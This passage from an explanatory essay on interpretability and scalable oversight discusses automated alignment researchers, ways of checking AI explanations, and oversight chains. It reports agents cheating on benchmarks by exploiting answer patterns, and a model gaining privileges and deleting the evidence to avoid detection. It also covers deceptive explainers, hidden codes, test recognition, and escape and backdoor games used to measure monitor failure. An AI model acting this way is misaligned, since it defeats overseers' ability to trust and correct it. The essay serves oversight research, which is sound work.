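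The proposal relies on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn most from tasks they can't quite do alone but can do with guidance. Kim and colleagues imagine a chess tutor with AlphaZero's knowledge. It might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvring, then set puzzles at that level and answer questions about them. The four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts had only fixed examples to learn from.

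A good AI tutor could help a learner get through each concept in a long chain faster, and could find out which ones the learner already knows and skip them. The learner would still have to learn the rest. Kim and colleagues offer hypothetical examples and no experiment with learners, so how much time a tutor would save is unknown.

Such an experiment would be hard to run well. Learners know different things and a model's answers vary, so every conversation would be different, and it would be hard to repeat a result or find out what caused it. Researchers could have AI systems play the learner, but Kim and colleagues think this would work only to some extent. For interpreter lag, the most useful test would be whether the person could recognise the concept in new cases after the conversation, without the tutor. Comparing the results with those of people who had studied fixed examples for the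 same time would show whether the conversation had helped.

The larger weakness is that the teacher has to cooperate. Kim and colleagues concede that their approach may not suit a model that sets out to deceive, and that a conversation may miss important behaviour. For safety-critical work, they think inspecting the network directly may be better. They see a chance for people to catch up now, while most models are largely cooperative.

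They do suggest one way to use conversation with a model that might be deceptive. Researchers would question the model while altering its internal activity, much as surgeons talk to a patient during brain surgery. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with changes that the researchers could see and it might not expect. This method is also untested, and it might be easier to defeat for a model that can reason about its own reasoning, as OpenAI says its newest models increasingly can.

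### Inventing better methods

So far AI has mostly applied methods that people designed. It would help much more if it could invent better ones. In an April 2026 Anthropic experiment, Claude agents looked for ways to supervise a strong model with a weaker one. This is a good test of whether AI can invent better methods, although the problem is related to interpretability rather than part of it.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a model with 0.5 billion parameters as the weak teacher and one with 4 billion as the strong student. The main task was to judge which of two chat replies was better. The student learned from the teacher's judgements, which were often wrong, so a student that copied them would recover none of the gap in performance between the two models.

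The agents that reached 97%, against 23% for two researchers, were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. They worked in parallel for five days, shared their results on a forum, and cost $22 per agent-hour. The comparison somewhat favors the agents. Two people working normal hours for a week put in about 100 hours, an eighth of the agents' total. The researchers were also adjusting four old methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit as many attempts as they liked for scoring.

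Some of the agents' methods used interpretability tools. One method, which recovered 93% of the gap, found a direction in the student's internal activity that seemed to separate true from false, then gave more weight to the teacher's answers that agreed with that direction. Wen and colleagues found most of the ideas simple and intuitive but called a few of them alien. So people may also need time to understand methods that AI invents.

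The agents also cheated. On maths problems, they did well without learning anything from the teacher by exploiting the fact that the most common answer was often right. On coding problems, they identified which solutions came from the same AI model and which models tended to be correct. The researchers therefore used the maths and coding tasks only to check whether ideas from the chat task carried over. The best idea worked on both, but another worked on maths and failed on code.

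The methods did worse at a larger scale. When the researchers tried one of the leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect their way of asking Claude for its preferences was too crude and a better one might still work. They also warn that the agents' ideas tend to exploit details of the models and data they were developed on.

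A follow-up in August found methods that transferred better. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the problem. They also helped on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

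For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after six hours. The people never saw any results and couldn't revise their ideas, so the contest wasn't equal. But starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers paid people $150 an hour.

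Chen and colleagues also tried to keep the work understandable. Before each training run, the agent had to write a short paper explaining its method and the reasons for it, and a second AI system checked the paper against the code. The agent couldn't change the paper after seeing the results. The researchers found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Papers like these let people see what the agents tried, but someone still has to read them.

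The researchers chose the ten problems partly because they all had public benchmarks. They contrast such problems with eliciting a model's latent knowledge, where flawed human judgement could let an automated researcher's mistakes go unnoticed. Interpretability is somewhere between the two, because researchers can at least measure whether a method helps predict what a network will do.

Building on this idea, one forecast among alignment researchers gives a 66% chance that AI will automate open-ended interpretability research, including the invention of new approaches, between 2027 and 2030. One AI would study a network and develop a way of analysing it. A second AI would then use that analysis on tasks the first had never seen, such as predicting which training examples would improve the network most. The first AI would be rewarded if its analysis made the second more accurate or saved it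 computing power. About 25 suitable tasks might be enough, but their answers would have to be checkable without an AI judge, because the first AI could learn to exploit the judge's biases.

The forecast's dates assume that the work needs AI with a time horizon of 40 to 1,000 hours and that time horizons double every 100 to 250 days. METR's latest figures show a doubling every 3.6 months, which is close to the fast end of that range. At that rate, models would go from 27 hours in November 2026 to 40 hours in about two months and 1,000 hours around the middle of 2028. At the slowest assumed rate, they would reach 1,000 hours in the middle of 2030. But METR measures time horizons on tasks with checkable answers, so its figures may overstate how close AI is to running a research programme.

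The same forecast also estimates what automated research would produce once it began to succeed.

| Result | Probability |
|---|---|
| A full translation of the network into terms people can understand | 5% |
| General structures that explain much of the network's performance | 35% |
| Separate tools for particular tasks, with little general insight | 25% |
| Methods that ignore the network's internals and work better | 15% |
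| Something else | 20% |

These are one person's guesses, but they imply that automating interpretability could easily fail to help people understand models. The estimated chance of a result that people could clearly learn from is only 40%. Even if AI found general structures, people might need more than a year to absorb them, so the new methods would have their own interpreter lag.

### Faster learning or less to learn

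AI can help people keep up with new concepts by raising r, the number they learn each month, or by lowering n, the number they need to learn. In the earlier example, a generation arrives every four months with 30 needed concepts, and people learn five a month. They would keep up if AI tutors raised their rate to 7.5 a month. They would also keep up if AI replaced some of their understanding, by answering every question about ten of the concepts so reliably that nobody had to learn them.

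Labelling mostly saves people time before they start to learn. In an earlier example, people needed six months just to check which of 300 unfamiliar features mattered. If most of those features were actually familiar concepts, people could use good labels to remove them from the list in an afternoon. Activation oracles and auditing agents mostly replace understanding, because they give an overseer an answer about the model without the concepts behind it. But an oracle could also speed up learning if a student used it to check guesses about a feature.

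In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez describes a system that would leave most of the understanding to AI. For example, when a doctor questions a diagnosis, the system reports that the model linked the patient's tiredness to iron deficiency because that is common at the patient's age. The doctor knows this patient is an exception and says so. An agent then finds the part of the model responsible, corrects it and checks for side effects. Barez judges an explanation by whether it lets the expert notice a mistake, which is a better standard than whether the expert likes the explanation.

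The doctor in this example can object because iron deficiency is a familiar idea. If the model had relied on a pattern in blood chemistry that no doctor knew, the system could report the pattern accurately, but the doctor would have no grounds for agreeing or disagreeing. The doctor would have to learn the concept first, or rely on the model's record of correct diagnoses instead.

Using an oracle instead of teaching people will usually look more attractive, because retraining an oracle for a new model takes hours, whereas teaching an expert a difficult concept may take months. But each concept that people skip adds to what they must learn before they can understand later concepts that depend on it. If a team relied on oracles for six generations of models, its members could have to work through a dozen concepts, each building on the last, to understand the one they needed for the seventh.

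## Can AI explanations be checked without trusting the model they describe?

People turn to an explainer model because they lack a concept, and without the concept they can't tell whether the explanation is right. For example, a doctor shown an unfamiliar pattern in blood chemistry has to trust the explanation or find a test that doesn't require understanding the concept. Kim and colleagues, who want models to teach people, accept that knowledge beyond any one person's grasp is hard to validate directly.

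Denamganaï points out that people can directly check only claims about the text a model has read, while overseers mostly care about what the model plans or intends. For example, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain extra privileges on a computer system during testing and then removed the evidence. Descriptions of its internal activity presented the removal as an attempt to avoid detection, according to *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026). Logs can confirm that the model removed the evidence, but they don't record why.

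### Why an explanation might be wrong

An explainer can make mistakes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their autoencoder's descriptions made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat through training. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about general themes were more accurate than names and quotations, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words were more likely to be true. Readers can therefore avoid many of these errors by ignoring details that appear only once.

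Training can also teach an explainer to give answers that score well. Bazzani and Mossing rewarded an autoencoder for true claims and penalised it for false ones. When they did this throughout training, its descriptions became vague and hedged, presumably because vague claims are hard to get wrong. They had more success when they trained it normally for 500 rounds, then added the reward for another 50.

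Ordinary training had a similar problem. The descriptions kept getting better at helping the reconstructor rebuild the model's activity, but after the first 100 rounds they became less likely to reveal when a book was written or to mention a plausible method for a maths problem. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that training made descriptions better at predicting a model's behaviour but also added more unsupported details to them.

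Models can also produce deliberately misleading explanations. These are the hardest to check, because random tests reveal unintentional errors, but a deceptive model could place its errors where people are unlikely to look.

An autoencoder's two networks might develop a private code, so that an ordinary English description carries a hidden message. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and the reconstructor still did almost as well. Denamganaï got a similar result with a different autoencoder. These tests make a private code unlikely in those models, but they wouldn't detect a lie in plain English.

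### Predicting new behaviour

People can test whether an explanation predicts what a model will do without trusting the explainer. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues tested 300 of OpenAI's 2023 neuron descriptions on new sentences. All 300 had scored at least 0.8, but only 64% of the phrases that fitted a description activated its neuron, and only 50% of the phrases that activated the neuron fitted its description. A neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to Wednesday in one sentence but not to Thursday in another.

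These descriptions had scored well because the original test used only ten passages per neuron, five of which contained its strongest activations. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Few random passages contain "2001", so the description will probably get a perfect score even though it is wrong about one of the two years it names. Huang and colleagues caught such errors by writing sentences that fitted each description.

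Random testing needs many cases to find a rare error. If an explanation fails on one input in a thousand, 100 random tests have about a 10% chance of revealing the failure, and it takes about 3,000 to reach a 95% chance. A deceptive explainer could make its failures even rarer.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) tested explanations by editing prompts. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misdescribed what a short function does in 26 of 30 answers. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", which suggested a range that the code didn't produce. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers, which supported the explanation that the names had misled it.

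The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Opus could also examine the model's activity with an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools improved its predictions over reading the transcript alone, and models from OpenAI and Google did no better with them. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but when the edit did change the behaviour, they stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time.

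This is a poor result for the tools, but the method lets researchers check an explanation without trusting the AI that proposed it. An AI investigator suggests a cause and a prompt edit to test it, and the researchers run the subject model 30 times on the edited prompt to see how its behaviour changes. A full investigation costs only $1 to $2. A poor investigator can still miss the real cause, or change two things at once and make the result hard to interpret.

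People also don't need the subject model's own account of itself for this kind of prediction. Karvonen and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour and trained a different model on the same data to predict the first model's behaviour. The second model predicted just as well, so they found no sign that the first had useful inside knowledge.

Alien concepts make such experiments harder to design. Renaming two inputs is easy, but people may not know which edit would remove a pattern that has no name. An investigator could try thousands of edits and find one that works, and people might still not understand what it changed.

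### Changing the feature

A description can predict when a feature is active and still be wrong about what the feature does. Researchers can test this by changing the feature and watching the model's output. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that this is a more independent check than reconstructing the model's activity from the description, because a description can contain enough information to identify that activity without correctly explaining what it does.

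In an Anthropic experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A map of its features suggested that it worked out "Texas" before answering "Austin". When researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". If the map had been wrong, the change would probably have had a different effect.

OpenAI's neuron descriptions did badly on a similar test. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and set selected neurons to the values they had taken for the year 2000. If those neurons carried the year, the model should have answered 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions had no more effect than neurons chosen at random. Neurons whose activity closely tracked the relevant words had much more effect, so the test could detect real causes.

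A successful intervention can have more than one explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description to say that even numbers would be penalised instead of rewarded, then changed Claude's activity to match. Claude's answers changed too, which they took as evidence that the description had revealed a belief. Šekrst and Geld reply that the change may have worked like an extra instruction in the prompt. They make a similar point about signs that a model knows it is being tested, because a feature that only detects artificial-looking prompts would respond to the same experiments.

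Interventions can also be slow. The Dallas map took a lot of human effort for a single prompt, and its features belonged to a simplified copy of the model. If a concept is alien, someone must also work out what effect to expect from the intervention. A correct prediction would show that the feature matters, but it wouldn't explain the idea behind it.

### A student and a second opinion

A useful explanation should help someone else do what the model does. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) proposes giving only the explanation to a separate model and asking it to reproduce the original decision. Researchers would also test each step described as important in the explanation. Removing the step should make the original model less confident, and supplying only that step should roughly recover the original prediction.

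The student model used to test an explanation should be trained separately from the subject model, because a copy of the subject could fill gaps in the explanation with what it already knows. The student should also be weak enough to fail without the explanation, like the earlier version of AlphaZero that Schut and colleagues used to filter chess concepts. If the student improves, the explanation contains something it can use, and people can see this without understanding the concept. But the student may have learned a shortcut that works only on the test cases, and a person might learn nothing from the same explanation.

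The result can also depend on how strong the student is. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour, then gave the explanations to student models that had to predict that behaviour. The explanations helped weak students but misled strong ones, because the explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Testing only on weak students would have missed this harm.

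Another check is to train several explainers separately and see whether they agree. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features generally supported their explainer's descriptions, which were often more specific than the features. Agreement between the two methods is therefore better evidence for the general theme of a description than for its details.

As with a probe and a human reviewer, agreement between explainers is much weaker evidence if they make the same mistakes. Suppose three explainers each misread 20% of features, and half of each one's errors come from a blind spot they share. All three will then misread at least 10% of features, compared with 0.8% if their errors were independent, and adding more explainers with that blind spot won't bring that below 10%. For an alien concept, the blind spot may be human language, because every explainer has to describe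 the concept in existing words and they may all choose the same familiar word that almost fits.

### What planted flaws can't test

How easily a tool finds a planted flaw depends heavily on how researchers planted it, as Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) show in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They trained 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military conversations.

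The researchers trained the models in different ways but made each quirk about equally strong in every version. A tool could easily find a quirk in one version and miss it in another. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers had mixed them into a model's normal training, and generally much harder when the model had learned them from another model's answers. A tool may therefore score well only because the quirk was easy to find.

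Karvonen and colleagues suggest why their tools did well on planted flaws but failed on natural behaviour. A planted flaw often appears as a concept unrelated to the prompt, such as a secret word. The causes of natural behaviour are usually in the prompt already, so an investigator has to work out which part matters.

More realistic training could reduce this difference, but the planted flaws would still be human concepts, so an explainer can succeed by producing the right word. If the model had a concept that people lack, the explainer might produce a familiar word that was close but wrong, and no judge would know it was wrong.

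Bazzani and Mossing get somewhat closer by testing facts that a model represents but can't reliably report. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of the writers of English essays. Qwen was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activity than when it read the essays. Interpretability tools can therefore reveal something that the model couldn't report when asked. But the researchers could mark the answers because they knew each writer's native language, and nobody would know the correct answers for an alien concept.

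### A chain of trusted models

A model that people already trust could interpret a slightly stronger successor. If people come to trust the successor, it could then interpret the next model. Each step would be small, as in incremental concept learning, but AI would do most of the learning.

But small losses would add up. If each link in the chain preserves 95% of what people need to know, about 60% remains after ten links (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). If a generation arrives every four months, ten links would take a little over three years. To keep 95% after ten links, each link would have to preserve about 99.5%.

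This calculation assumes that each link loses a random 5% of what is left. If every link loses the same 5%, the chain preserves 95%, although the missing part may include the most unfamiliar concepts. An interpreter that misunderstands one concept may also misunderstand others that depend on it, and then less than 60% would remain.

Repair could stop the decline. Suppose that after each link people recover a fifth of everything lost so far, perhaps by running new experiments or consulting older models. If kₙ is the share that remains after n links, then

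kₙ₊₁ = 0.95kₙ + 0.2(1 − 0.95kₙ).

The share then levels off at about 83%. But people can repair only the losses they notice, so they would still need checks that don't depend on the chain.

A single deceptive model could do much more damage than these averages suggest, because it could mislead people about every model after it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that failures may persist across successive models if corrections fail. It recommends independent review and records of where evidence came from, so reviewers can tell whether two apparently separate findings depend on the same source.

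### How oversight changes with the gap

The length of a useful chain depends on how well a weaker model can oversee a stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) studied this with four games in which a guard tries to stop an opponent. In Mafia, villagers look for a hidden killer, and in Debate, a judge hears two models argue for opposite answers. In Backdoor Code, an inspector looks for a hidden flaw in a program. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company.

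They gave each model one Elo rating as a guard and another as an opponent. If the guard's rating is G and the opponent's is H, the guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A guard 400 points below its opponent therefore wins about 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues also estimated how both ratings rise with a model's general ability. They used these estimates to calculate how often a chain succeeds when its last model is 400 points above the first guard in general ability. Each figure below assumes the number of links that works best for that game.

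| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. Success rates generally fall further as the gap widens.

A longer chain makes each link easier because the gap between neighbouring models is smaller, but every link has to succeed. The next table applies the same formula to two simple cases with a total gap of 400 points. In both cases, as a model's general ability rises, its skills at evading and guarding improve equally. In the last column, the guard also has a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability.

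| Links | Chance of success with no advantage | Chance of success with a 400-point advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 3 | 3% | 56% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 31% |

Adding links to a chain of oversight helps only when the overseers already have an advantage. Even then, a second link helps a little and more than two do harm. Without an advantage, extra links only add chances to fail.

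These figures are a rough guide at best. The researchers told the models to misbehave, so a model with hidden aims of its own might act differently. They tested only single links and calculated the results for whole chains, so they don't know whether real errors would build up or partly cancel. In Backdoor Code, stronger opponents succeeded more often mainly because more of their flaws worked, not because they hid them better. And a guard in these games only has to catch an opponent, which may be easier than explaining an unfamiliar concept.

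*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) suggests that the best way to help an overseer depends on how weak the overseer is. It compares debate with a method in which two AI advisers work through their disagreement together. The collaborative method did 6.3% better than debate with the weakest judges, but 3.7% and 2.8% worse with stronger ones. The comparison used only one pair of advisers.

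*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a result that raises a concern about using a chain of models, because most of the judges in the chain would be AI. However, the commercial models that debated were only slightly more capable than those that judged, which may partly explain the mixed results for AI judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more encouraging. It studies tasks such as coding, where the judge can see the whole answer but may need a critic's help to check it. Similarly, an interpreter studying an unfamiliar feature can read all the example passages but finds it hard to see what they have in common.

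### Why proofs are easier to check

Mathematicians can accept a Lean proof from an AI they don't trust, because a small core program checks the proof. A false proof could pass only if that program had a flaw. People still have to make sure the formal statement means what they intended, but they don't need to read the proof.

An English explanation of a feature has no checker like this, because it usually isn't exact enough to be strictly true or false. OpenAI described one neuron as responding to "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves open whether the neuron should respond to a question mark. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions include the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues suggest that it might be better to write explanations in a programming language. A computer could then test whether the code matched the feature, but people would still have to understand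 the code, which could be very long for an alien concept.

For very small networks, researchers have built something close to a proof checker. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 one-layer networks to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63 (*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024). They found that the networks attend most to the largest number and copy it to the output. They then used this explanation to write programs that calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights.

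The program treats any part of the network that the explanation doesn't cover as doing as much harm as it could. A poor explanation therefore gives a low minimum but never a false one. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) says the method turns an explanation into a formal guarantee, however the explanation was obtained. People could therefore use an explanation from a model they didn't trust at all. The table gives the average results for three methods.

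| Method | Guaranteed accuracy | Calculations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Try every possible input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Use the network's main parts to cut the number of cases | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use much more of the explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |

Using the network's main parts cut the computation needed for the check by a factor of about four million and lowered the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The shorter proofs needed more understanding of the network, and more accurate explanations gave better guarantees.

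The method works poorly when many parts of a network have small effects that nobody can explain. In practice these effects may do little harm, but a guarantee has to hold even if they combine in the worst possible way. With enough of these parts, the guaranteed accuracy becomes too low to be useful. A language model has far more of them than a one-layer network does.

Overseers would also need an exact statement to prove. Finding the largest of four numbers is easy to define exactly, but nobody has an equally exact definition of a model deceiving its overseers. If such a definition depended on an alien concept, people would need to understand the concept before they could tell whether the proof was about deception.

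### What people still have to trust

Each check removes a different reason for trusting the model or its explainer.

| Check | What people can find out for themselves | What they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Predict behaviour on new inputs | Whether the explanation works in the test cases | That the model behaves the same way outside the tests |
| Change the feature | Whether the feature affects the output | That the effect means what the explainer claims |
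| Teach an independent student | Whether the explanation contains useful information | That the student learned the concept and not a shortcut |
| Compare separate explainers | Whether one explainer made an unusual error | That the explainers don't share the same errors |
| Use a chain of models | Whether an already trusted model's account fits the new one | Every earlier link in the chain |
| Prove a formal guarantee | Whether the guarantee holds for this network | That the formal statement covers what matters |

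Combining checks can reduce how much people need to trust the model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a method in which someone accepts an AI's answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a known maximum probability of passing a false claim. For most checks on explanations, nobody knows that maximum, because measuring it requires explanations that people can already recognise as false.

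If the explainer is honest, testing its explanations with a mixture of predictions and interventions should catch many errors. If training might have taught it to score well on those checks, researchers can use new ones that weren't part of its training. If the explainer may be deceptive, they should get its final explanation before choosing the tests, so that it can't tailor the explanation to them. They also need to watch for the model being explained recognising the tests and changing its behaviour.

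People who don't understand a concept may choose the wrong tests. Suppose an explainer describes AlphaZero's queen retreat as a way to protect the king, and the description correctly predicts the program's moves in 200 positions. An expert who understood the real idea behind the retreat might know which position would prove the description wrong. Someone who didn't could only keep trying positions or have another AI choose them. If another AI chose them, that person would need a reason to trust its choices.
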